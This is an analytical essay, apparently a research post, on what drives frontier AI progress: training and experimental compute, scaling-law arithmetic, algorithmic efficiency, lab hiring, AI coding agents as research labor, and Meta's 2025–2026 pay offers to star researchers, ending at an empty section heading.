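Customers' conversations and coding sessions also give a lab data on where its model fails and which tasks people want done, and the lab can train on some of this data. Business customers often forbid this training, so a lab that sells mainly to businesses benefits less. Competitors can also train on a model's outputs. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude, Anthropic's model, to train its own. In that case, Anthropic's spending on inference helped a follower catch up and did little to advance the frontier.

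Labs also use existing models to write training data for new ones, and reinforcement learning requires a model to generate huge numbers of attempts at a task. This is technically inference, but the estimates above already count it as research because they divide compute by purpose. The objection would be stronger if they had counted all inference as serving customers.

The distinction between research and inference becomes less useful as AI systems do more of the research. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic also warned investors in its amended filing that its models might imminently meet the company's own threshold for dramatically accelerating progress. A chip that runs a customer's coding agent could later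 run an agent on Anthropic's own research, if Anthropic controls the chip and is willing to give up the revenue. The labs' inference capacity is therefore partly a reserve of research compute, and its value for research depends on how well the models can do research.

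## How much capability additional compute buys

A lab can use extra compute to make its models more capable, either by training the next model with more operations or by running more experiments to find better training methods. A simple formula predicts the returns from larger training runs fairly well. Experiments and other development work accounted for about 90% of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024, but their returns are much harder to measure.

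### Larger training runs

In the first stage of training, pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token of a text. Developers score these predictions by their loss, or log-perplexity. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) illustrates the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words, and the developer takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to "chocolate". The loss is the average of these values over all the tokens, so better predictions give a lower loss.

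Loss can't fall to zero, because nobody could guess every word of a text. The part that training can remove, the reducible error, tends to follow a power law:

reducible error ∝ (training compute)^(−α)

Suppose α is 0.05. Ten times the compute then multiplies the reducible error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89.

| Training compute | Reducible error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.79 |
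| 1,000 | 0.71 |
| About 1 million | 0.50 |

Each tenfold increase in training compute removes another 11% of what is left. To get this improvement every two years, a lab has to multiply its training compute by about 3.2 each year. If compute per dollar improves 45% a year, its spending on training runs has to grow about 2.2-fold a year. With a flat budget, the same improvement would take about six years.

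Ten times the compute cuts loss by only 11%, but small reductions in loss have come with large changes in what models can do. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the loss of the company's models on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training (Pachocki, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026). GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics.

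These losses mean that the typical probability the model gave to the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. The last increase compounds over 100 tokens, so the later model gives the real text about three million times the probability that GPT-4 does. Slightly better predictions plausibly matter a great deal for programs and proofs, which are long chains of tokens in which one mistake can spoil the result. But we can't tell from the loss which abilities will appear when. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would arrive at which loss.

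Test scores give a more direct measure. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use an estimate from Epoch AI's work that a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises about 6.5 points each time training compute multiplies by 2.718, which is about 4.5 points per doubling and 15 per tenfold increase. For scale, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025. Scores plotted against the logarithm of compute have looked close to a straight line over many orders of magnitude, much as Altman's formula would suggest.

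OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen much faster since February 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the company's data and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until that month and by about 0.156 a year afterward, roughly seven times as fast. Raschka points out that the chart plots loss against time, and he would still like to see it plotted against training compute. Without that plot, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the fall came from bigger training runs and how much from better methods.

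The power law can't settle this either, because the compute required depends on how much of the loss is irreducible. With an exponent of 0.05, lowering the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 through compute alone would take about 37 times the compute if all of the loss were reducible, and about 1,000 times if 0.4 of it were irreducible. The shape of the curve may also be partly an artifact. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4, which may affect the comparison, and that the company admits its test set is small. He doubts that these problems explain the acceleration.

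### Getting more from a smaller run

Bigger training runs explain little of the progress between 2023 and late 2025. Mowshowitz reads the same data as showing that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except for the larger GPT-4.5. Nearly all the gains came from post-training, particularly the reinforcement learning that produced reasoning models.

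Models with similar pretraining loss can differ considerably in capability. GPT-4o and o3 had nearly the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's internal capability index, which combines many tests. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Anthropic's own Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses and scored 130, 133 and 140. The models took the tests under somewhat different conditions, which could explain a gap of three points but probably not the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3.

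GPT-5 is the clearest case of a better model from a smaller training run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5, unlike earlier GPTs, very likely used less training compute than its predecessor. Until about September 2024, most language models used around 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New techniques then improved post-training enough that developers could cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a lab that had been spending $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could get an equally good model by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training.

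According to Epoch AI, OpenAI did not apply the new techniques to a model of GPT-4.5's size because post-training it would have required more experiments, time and high-quality data than OpenAI had while under pressure from competitors. OpenAI was therefore limited partly by compute for experiments, not for the final training run. Its spending on research compute rose sharply in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, even though it took less to train.

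This kind of saving happens only once. By one estimate, labs were increasing post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at 1% of pretraining compute would match it after eight months, and further increases would then be expensive. Epoch AI therefore expected training compute to start growing again with GPT-6. Bengio and colleagues likewise found that improvements came increasingly from post-training, but that extra compute for initial training still helped.

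### How much of progress came from bigger runs

A method that halves the compute needed for a given capability is worth as much as doubling the compute, so algorithmic progress and training compute can be measured on the same scale. Estimates of yearly algorithmic progress vary widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates about sixfold. Cunningham and colleagues list an earlier estimate of threefold for pretraining alone and a 2026 estimate of tenfold for the whole process.

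The growth rate of training compute also depends on which models one counts. The long-run trend for the largest models is 4–5-fold a year. But Epoch AI found that most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, which is growth of at most 1.55-fold a year. If capability depends on the product of compute and algorithmic efficiency, each contributes to progress in proportion to the logarithm of its growth factor. The table gives the share of progress that larger training runs would explain.

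| Yearly algorithmic progress | Training compute grows 4.5-fold a year | Training compute grows 1.55-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 58% | 29% |
| Sixfold | 46% | 20% |
| Tenfold | 40% | 16% |

The right-hand column fits 2023–2025 better. On those figures, algorithms account for 71–84% of progress, close to the 60% or 80% guessed in *My picture of the present in AI*.

This arithmetic depends on a better algorithm being equally useful at every size of training run, which it may not be. Cunningham and colleagues report that Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found pretraining algorithms improving about 1.5-fold a year at small scale but 2.5-fold at frontier scale. At those rates, five years of progress would yield a nearly 100-fold gain for a developer at the frontier but less than an eightfold gain for one limited to small runs. If those estimates are right, much of the progress attributed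 to algorithms in the table depended on having enough compute to exploit them.

However, some evidence suggests that small-scale methods can improve quickly too, at least for a well-known target. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training needed to match GPT-2, a small model by today's standards, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

Labs can also overstate their efficiency gains when they compare models trained with different amounts of compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A lab trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Matching the 2026 model with the 2025 methods would have taken 10^26 operations, so the new methods look about 3.3 times as efficient. But if the lab tries the new methods on a run of 10^25, they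 might only match a run of 2.5 × 10^25 with the old ones, a 2.5-fold gain. The larger run accounts for the difference. Davidson thinks the bias is small because labs probably compare methods every few months, before training compute has grown much. Estimates that span many years, like the 100-fold figure, are more prone to it.

### Compute for experiments

The effect of extra research compute depends on its elasticity, the percentage by which research speeds up when research compute rises by 1%. If the elasticity is ε:

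pace of research ∝ (research compute)^ε

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) assumes that ε, the exponent on research compute, is 0.5, so a lab with four times the compute advances twice as fast, and one with twice the compute advances 41% faster. *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (Barlark, 2026), an AI-written summary of a post, describes a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt with a similar exponent for compute, 0.45, and an exponent of 0.55 for labor. These values are assumptions chosen to be plausible, and nobody has measured them.

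Gan applies the elasticity to a hypothetical period that begins when AI automates machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A lab that uses half its compute for capability research gets through this period in 18 months. Halving that share slows research by 29% at first and adds 4.1 months. If the 29% slowdown persisted, the period would last about 25 months, but the lab's compute doubles every six months, so a slower lab does the later work with more chips. By the same formula, doubling research compute from the start shortens the period from 18 months to 14.4.

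Another way to estimate an elasticity is to look at budgets. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a lab spends its money as efficiently as possible, the elasticity of research effort to an input equals that input's share of spending. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If compute accounts for most of the rest, doubling it with the same staff would raise research effort by up to 59%. But this estimate reflects only what the lab's managers believe about returns, and doubling research effort may not double progress.

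The elasticity need not stay constant either. It depends on whether compute can substitute for researchers. Economists often write this as:

research effort = (½ × L^ρ + ½ × E^ρ)^(1/ρ)

L is labor, E is compute for experiments, and the elasticity of substitution is 1/(1−ρ). When the elasticity is zero, labor and compute work only in fixed proportions, like drivers and cars. The table shows how much research effort rises when compute grows but the number of researchers stays the same.

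| Elasticity of substitution | Twice the compute | Ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.82 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.16 |
| Unlimited (perfect substitutes) | 1.50 | 5.50 |

How easily compute can substitute for researchers hardly matters when compute doubles, unless the two must be used in nearly fixed proportions. It matters a lot for the much larger increases that labs have planned. If the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, no amount of compute could more than double research effort without more researchers.

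Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute from changes in their relative price. If compute gets cheaper and labs shift a larger share of their spending to it, the two are probably good substitutes. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. The data are poor, and nobody knows whether experiments have to get bigger as frontier models do. If a useful experiment always takes, say, a thousandth of the compute of a frontier training run, a lab that doubles the compute for both its training run and its experiments can run only as many experiments as before. Gundlach and colleagues' result makes it more plausible that experiments have to grow, since a method that helps only at large scale is hard to discover with small tests.

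Labs could get better evidence by randomly giving some teams more compute and others more staff, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

AI agents may change how much capability additional compute buys, because a lab can now use chips to run AI workers as well as experiments. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. To the extent that these agents can replace researchers, a lab that buys chips is also buying labor, so a shortage of human researchers limits it less.

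### What Anthropic and Google DeepMind say

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote that algorithms deserved most of the credit for recent progress (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan nevertheless called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

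Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish likewise said that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind Claude, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports his clarification that the figure, under 10²⁶ FLOPs for most of the year's Claude models, includes reinforcement learning. The low figure therefore can't be explained by Anthropic moving compute from pretraining to a later stage and not counting it. A commenter on the same page noted that the largest models could still have used more, since the figure covers only most models. McCandlish also thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, so the figure may not hold for other labs.

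Kaplan's two statements are consistent because a run of 10^26 operations costs little compared with what Anthropic spends on compute. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second in typical training formats. At 40% utilization and $2.50 per chip-hour, the run takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs roughly $170 million. Anthropic spent $9.8 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, found that this spending has grown from $433 million in 2023. The chips Anthropic is estimated to have had at the end of 2025 could have completed the run in about two and a half days, so the company can't need most of its chips for final training runs of this size. Customers use many of them, and compute contributes to better models mainly through experiments.

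Google DeepMind credited compute more directly. Decrypt (2026), in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, reported in October that the lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend, which DeepMind attributed to more compute and organizational investment. This need not contradict Kaplan, who was explaining progress over several years, while DeepMind was explaining why one model beat a trend that already included better algorithms. The reported explanation also does not separate the effect of compute from that of organizational investment. A month later, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International (2026), so DeepMind's account may be changing.

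Other explanations of the recent acceleration focus less on compute but don't rule it out. METR gave a range of 1.3 to 3 times for Anthropic's roughly twofold speedup, and thought that AI doing research probably caused most of it (Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suspects a simpler cause, that Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, begun in 2024). OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each lab therefore had one speedup, which would fit this explanation.

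Even if METR is right, testing the extra ideas required buying more chips. Barlark summarizes an argument that a lab whose researchers become more productive will expand its experimental compute to match, so compute should get about 45% of the credit that METR gives to AI. That share comes directly from the exponent Greenblatt assumed, so it shows how much the choice of elasticity matters but doesn't measure how much compute contributed.

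### Doubling a lab's budget

Suppose a lab doubles its budget for model development and keeps it at twice what it would otherwise have been. If prices don't change, the lab gets twice the training compute, experimental compute and research labor.

Doubling the compute in a training run helps as soon as the lab completes the run. If algorithms improve threefold a year and training compute grows 4.5-fold, the lab would have reached the same result about 3.2 months later without the extra money. At the other growth rates in the earlier table, the head start ranges from about two to five and a half months. It is shortest when progress is fastest, because others then catch up with the doubling sooner.

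Research takes longer to produce gains. Cunningham and colleagues tentatively assume that algorithmic efficiency and total research effort have both about tripled each year, which implies that doubling research effort eventually doubles algorithmic efficiency. If the elasticity of research speed to the total research budget is 0.5, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's research equation gives the path below. Each figure is relative to what the lab would have achieved on its old budget.

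| Years after doubling | Speed of algorithmic progress | Algorithmic efficiency | Total head start, including the larger training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +41% | +0% | 3.2 months |
| 1 | +20% | +38% | 4.7 months |
| 2 | +11% | +63% | 5.4 months |
| 3 | +6% | +78% | 5.9 months |
| Long run | +0% | +100% | 6.4 months |

Research is 41% faster at first, but the advantage mostly disappears within three years because the lab uses up the easier discoveries sooner. The lab ends up about half a year ahead, or nearly 11 months ahead if training compute grows only 1.55-fold a year. Either estimate could be too high if experiments have to grow with the frontier, or too low if better AI speeds up research enough to offset the diminishing returns.

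A single lab that doubled its budget might nearly double its compute by outbidding its rivals for chips, but the whole industry could not. If every lab doubled its budget at once and the supply of chips had an elasticity of 1, each would get only 41% more compute. Because the gains depend on the logarithm of compute, this would give half the head start that a doubling would. The effect of the labs' extra spending on researchers depends on whether a larger workforce produces proportionally more ideas.

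## Whether a larger AI workforce speeds up research

OpenAI and Anthropic have each more than doubled their staff per year, on average, since 2023. But most of their recent job openings are not for researchers, and other fields have needed more and more researchers just to keep progressing at the same rate.

### How fast the labs are hiring

In 2023, Anthropic grew from 85 employees to 300 and OpenAI from 375 to 770, as The Information reported. Anthropic's stock market filing gives firmer figures for later years, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). OpenAI's later figures come from the press. Palazzolo and Muppidi, in *OpenAI*, an organization chart, put its staff above 3,000 in November 2025. Fortune (2026) reported about 4,500 in March 2026 and a plan to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year. The last column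 of the table comes from a workforce data firm, in Revelio Labs' *How many employees does Anthropic have?*

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic, as estimated by Revelio Labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 375 | 85 | |
| End of 2023 | 770 | 300 | 729 |
| End of 2024 | | 940 | 1,341 |
| Late 2025 | over 3,000 | | 3,134 |
| During 2026 | 4,500 (March) | 5,300 (September) | 4,747 (second quarter) |
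| End of 2026 | 8,000 (planned) | | |

Anthropic's staff has grown about 2.7-fold a year since the end of 2024, and OpenAI's grew about 2.2-fold a year between late 2023 and March 2026. These estimates can be well off. Revelio Labs' figure for Anthropic at the end of 2024 is 43% above the one in the company's own filing. It is unclear whether OpenAI is on course for 8,000 employees. Palazzolo's later version of the organization chart, *OpenAI*, still listed roughly 4,500 in July 2026, so either hiring had stalled or the figure was out of date.

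Google DeepMind is harder to compare. Epoch AI's *New AI Companies Data Hub* described both rivals as still well behind it in headcount in 2025. But Epoch AI points out that many OpenAI employees do support jobs that other parts of Google do for DeepMind, so equal headcounts would not mean equal numbers of researchers.

Few of the new jobs are in research. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) reports that research made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI in March 2026. Sales and related roles made up 31% and 28%, up from 17% and 18% a year earlier. If OpenAI hired 3,500 people in those proportions, about 245 would be researchers. That estimate is crude, because one posting can lead to ten hires or none, and it leaves out the many engineers who build the systems that experiments run on. Still, total headcount is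 probably growing faster than research staff.

A lab's hiring also overstates growth in the world's research workforce. Many of OpenAI's technical staff came from Google, Nvidia or Meta, and a researcher who changes employer or country adds nothing to the global total. A doctorate takes around five years, so universities cannot quickly train more researchers during a hiring boom. Submissions to NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, are a rough measure of the wider field's growth. They rose 38%, from 15,671 in 2024 to 21,575 in 2025, though some of that may be the same people writing more papers.

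### The research production function

Economists usually describe the link between researchers and discoveries with a formula that goes back to Charles Jones's work in the 1990s:

growth in knowledge = a × L^λ × A^(−β)

Growth in knowledge is the percentage by which knowledge improves each year. L is the number of researchers, and A is the stock of knowledge, which for AI can be algorithmic efficiency. The constant a covers everything else that affects the pace, such as the quality of researchers' tools. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers add when they work at the same time, and β (beta) measures how much harder the next improvement becomes as knowledge accumulates. This is Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's research equation, divided by A and with researchers in place of experimental compute.

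If λ is 0.5 and a lab doubles its researchers from 100 to 200, knowledge grows 2^0.5, or about 1.41, times as fast, so each researcher's average contribution falls by 29%. The table shows how the pace of research changes for other values of λ.

| λ | Twice the researchers | 2.7 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.70 | 10.00 |
| 0.75 | 1.68 | 2.11 | 5.62 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 1.64 | 3.16 |
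| 0.25 | 1.19 | 1.28 | 1.78 |

A value below 1 reflects the duplication effect, where two teams try the same idea in the same month, or one spends weeks on an approach that another has already found useless. Rising difficulty is a separate and more lasting problem, because a lab can remove duplication by shrinking its staff but cannot bring back the easy discoveries.

As with experimental compute, a β above zero means the number of researchers has to keep growing just to keep research at the same pace. Steady hiring growth therefore sustains AI progress rather than accelerating it.

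### Bloom and colleagues on rising difficulty

The best-known evidence on rising difficulty is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They calculated research productivity for several industries and for the American economy as a whole:

research productivity = growth rate ÷ effective number of researchers

The effective number of researchers can be estimated by dividing research spending by the wage of highly educated workers. Spending on equipment then counts as research effort, but a general pay rise does not.

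Bloom and colleagues' clearest case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. The industry sustained this growth of roughly 35% a year from the early 1970s to 2014, but by the end it took 18 times as much research effort as at the start, so research productivity had fallen by almost 7% a year. Across the whole American economy, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth had slowed, so research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41. They also found that research productivity had declined for crop yields, for medicine and at most of the companies they examined.

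Their main calculation sets λ to 1, which assumes that researchers don't duplicate each other's work, so some of the measured decline could come from duplication rather than rising difficulty. Both reduce a company's return from hiring more people.

Bloom and colleagues estimate β at 0.2 for chips and 3.1 for the whole economy. This means each doubling of transistor density took about 15% more research effort than the last, while each doubling of the economy's productivity took more than eight times as much. Cunningham and colleagues' tentative figures imply that each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes twice the effort of the last, so AI research is getting harder faster than chip research did for the same proportional gain. AI has still progressed quickly because research effort has grown so much, whereas chipmakers needed only about 7% more each year.

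### Does hiring run into the same limits in AI?

The labs have so far added compute faster than people, which eases the worry that more researchers will have to share the same chips. OpenAI's data center power grew more than ninefold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, while its staff grew roughly fourfold, so power per employee about doubled. Compute per employee rose more than that, because newer chips do more computation per megawatt. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts growth in compute spending at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI, faster than either has been hiring. Customers now use much of that compute, but OpenAI's research compute still roughly tripled in 2025.

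A more immediate problem is that newcomers need training. When a company grows 2.7-fold in a year, at least 63% of its staff have been there for less than a year. In an invented example, a lab doubles from 100 researchers to 200. If each newcomer works at half speed at first and takes up a fifth of an experienced colleague's time, the lab has the equivalent of 130 researchers, and with λ at 0.5 its research speeds up by only 14%. The loss shrinks as people learn, but a lab that keeps growing this fast always has new people to train. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used the slogan "talent density beats talent mass" when explaining slower hiring in November 2024, according to Contrary Research. Anthropic's staff has since grown more than fivefold.

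Secrecy probably causes more duplication between labs than within them. If three labs each assign 100 people to the same problem and publish nothing, the industry pays 300 people for knowledge that 100 could have produced. Researchers who change employers take some of what they know with them, so poaching may reduce this waste even though it adds nobody to the world's workforce. How much work the labs repeat is unknown because of this secrecy.

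The counterargument is that new people don't have to work on the old problems. They bring ideas from other fields and open up directions where easy discoveries remain. Reasoning models became one such direction in 2024. In the formula, a new direction raises *a* or returns difficulty to the low level of an earlier stage.

Bloom and colleagues addressed this objection by looking at the whole economy as well as single industries. The national figures include every new industry that researchers opened up, and research productivity still fell. This is fairly strong evidence that new directions don't cancel out rising difficulty over decades. It is much weaker evidence about a period of two or three years, in which one successful new direction can outweigh everything else. It is also doubtful that mass hiring finds such directions sooner if they come mainly from a few exceptional people.

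### Counting AI agents as workers

Counting only people now leaves out much of the labor in AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, its research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays (eight hours of running time each) for every human workday. Before June, agents had run for fewer hours than people had worked. At customer prices, the median researcher used more than $600 worth of coding agents a day, and the top tenth used more than $7,000 worth. OpenAI considers its agents capable of working as research interns, meaning they can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

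In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the value of this usage had recently been doubling roughly every month. That can't continue for long, because after another year at the same rate the median researcher would be using about $2.5 million worth of agents a day. Willison (2026) noted that usage stayed near $150 a day from June into July and then rose sharply, and guessed that staff had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. A single better model may therefore explain much of the monthly doubling.

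The research speedup depends on how much an agent-workday contributes, which nobody has measured. The table shows the production function's results for OpenAI's ratio of 3.1, with λ set to 0.5.

| Value of an agent-workday, in human workdays | Effective workforce | Speed of research |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.14 |
| 0.5 | 2.6 | 1.60 |
| 1 | 4.1 | 2.02 |

So the same usage figure is compatible with a slight speedup or a doubling. OpenAI's other data suggest that agents are far from interchangeable with researchers. Among the tasks agents completed successfully that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. Experiments per researcher reached their highest level since tracking began in January 2025, but researchers also had much more compute. OpenAI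 expects research to speed up less than these numbers rise, because the tasks that agents can't do become the bottleneck.

One problem with rapid hiring is that newcomers' questions take up experienced researchers' time. Agents might ease this problem by answering some of those questions. Several teams that held office hours to help colleagues fix failing experiments saw attendance drop in 2026, and one stopped holding them.

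However, Philip Trammell, Epoch AI's head of economics, argues in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that standard models wrongly let any number of virtual researchers work in parallel, because someone has to divide the work, coordinate it and combine the results. If he is right, λ falls as the workforce grows, and a hundred times as many agents would speed up research by less than the tenfold that a constant λ of 0.5 implies.

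Better agents could still make human hiring less important. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress would accelerate without any growth in human labor or training compute if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that each point has added roughly 9% since coding agents arrived, although the effect has been getting stronger. On those numbers, labs still need more people and training compute to maintain the current pace of progress.

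Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose tracking automation through the capital share of AI research spending, which is the part spent on compute rather than people. This share should rise if agents take over researchers' work. Anthropic's accounts allow only a company-wide calculation, in which compute's share of combined spending on compute and personnel fell from about 81% in the first half of 2025 to 74% in the first half of 2026. The main reason was a $1.9 billion rise in stock-based pay, without which compute's share would have been about 88%.

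Even a figure that covered only research would describe what a lab buys, and the share could rise because chips became more expensive or agents wasted more tokens. Chan and colleagues therefore treat the share as a sign of automation, not a measure of AI progress.

Evidence of faster research has to come from the models themselves. METR (2026) points out that researchers can see capabilities accelerating only after a lab has built the better model, and must then separate the agents' contribution from that of human researchers and extra training compute. OpenAI's agent use rose sharply in late July 2026, so its effect would show up mainly in models the company finished months later.

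## Bidding for elite researchers

Since 2025, AI companies have paid very large sums for a few researchers, on the theory that their judgment determines how well a lab spends billions of dollars on compute. Such pay can make sense for the company but add very little to AI progress overall, because most of these researchers already worked at another lab.

### What Meta offered

Meta started the bidding war in mid-2025, when it set up Meta Superintelligence Labs. Its Llama 4 model had met a tepid reception, and Fortune (2025) attributed the aggressive recruiting to a need to catch up with rivals. In its largest payment, Meta spent $14.3 billion on 49% of the data supplier Scale AI and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, according to *Meta ramps up AI efforts by paying $14.3 billion* (O'Brien, 2025). That sum is confirmed, but it bought a stake in a business that the deal valued at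 about $29 billion, so only the amount Meta overpaid for the stake, if any, counts as the price of hiring Wang.

Figures for individual researchers are much less certain. OODA Loop's *Here’s What Mark Zuckerberg Is Offering Top AI Talent* summarizes a WIRED report that Meta made at least ten very high offers to OpenAI staff, worth up to $300 million over four years. Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* (2025) collects other figures from the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg.

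| Recipient | Reported terms | Original report | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least ten OpenAI staff | Up to $300 million over four years, over $100 million of it in the first | WIRED | Meta called such reports false |
| Matt Deitke | $250 million over four years, up to $100 million of it in the first | New York Times | Meta declined to comment |
| Andrew Tulloch | Up to $1.5 billion over at least six years | Wall Street Journal | Meta: "inaccurate and ridiculous" |
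| Ruoming Pang | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Bloomberg | Meta declined to comment |
| Lucas Beyer and two colleagues | $100 million signing bonus | Several outlets | Beyer: "fake news" |

Some of these are offers that researchers turned down. Tulloch had not accepted his when the Wall Street Journal described it, and one senior researcher declined to become chief scientist.

The packages were also mostly stock, so their value depends on Meta's share price and usually on how long the recruit stays. But WIRED's sources said the first year's stock vested immediately, which makes it nearly as good as cash. According to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, the offers included large cash bonuses and compensation for stock that recruits forfeited by leaving their old employers. For example, a recruit who forfeits $40 million of stock for a $100 million package gains only $60 million.

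Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, implied that only a few people in very senior roles might have received offers on this scale, and said the terms were a mix of things rather than a sign-on bonus. *Meta is offering multi-million pay for AI researchers* notes that most of Meta's named officers already earned $20–24 million a year, so $100 million over four years would be ordinary pay for a top executive there, and was remarkable mainly because it went to researchers.

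Meta has confirmed that AI hiring raised its total pay bill. Meta (2025) told investors in October that employee compensation was growing faster because of technical hires, particularly AI talent. Meta (2026) gave the same explanation the following July, shortly after cutting about 8,000 jobs. The hiring spree was short. By August 2025 Meta had hired more than 50 AI researchers and engineers, and it then froze hiring in its AI division, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by HR Dive.

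### Rivals' responses, and who stayed

OpenAI began raising pay in response, according to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*. The Verge reported in August 2025 that OpenAI had promised about 1,000 researchers and engineers special bonuses, paid over two years and worth several million dollars each for the most sought-after employees. Retention bonuses make research more expensive without producing more of it, though they may prevent the disruption of losing someone.

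Other companies hired a startup's founders and licensed its technology instead of buying the whole business. Microsoft did this with Inflection in 2024, and Google did it with Character.AI later that year and with the coding company Windsurf in July 2025. The press reported prices of about $650 million, $2.7 billion and $2.4 billion, respectively. Much of that money went to the startups' investors, and outsiders can't tell how much of it was for hiring the people, so these deals are poor evidence of what a researcher is worth.

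Many of the star researchers soon moved again. Tulloch did join Meta, but left in September 2026 after waiting for the company to launch its new Muse models and assistant (Albergotti, 2026, *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*). Whatever he was offered, he stayed far less than six years. Luke Metz went from the startup Thinking Machines Lab back to OpenAI in early 2026 and on to Meta by August. *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026) describes him as the latest of several to move between rival labs. In late June 2026, Meta also recruited the founders and other staff of Virtue AI, a safety startup, but let them go about three months later, blaming a clash of working styles (전, 2026, *메타, AI 안전 전문가들 영입 3개월 만에 해고*). A Meta spokesperson told Gold (2026), in *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*, that the arrangement "didn’t work out as planned".

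Investors also funded researchers who wanted to leave the big labs. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised about $2 billion in July 2025, before it had a product. Reflection AI, whose founders came from Google DeepMind, raised a similar amount that October and announced its first model, Beam, a year later. According to Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Meta released a stronger open model before Reflection released its own.

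### When $75 million a year is a bargain

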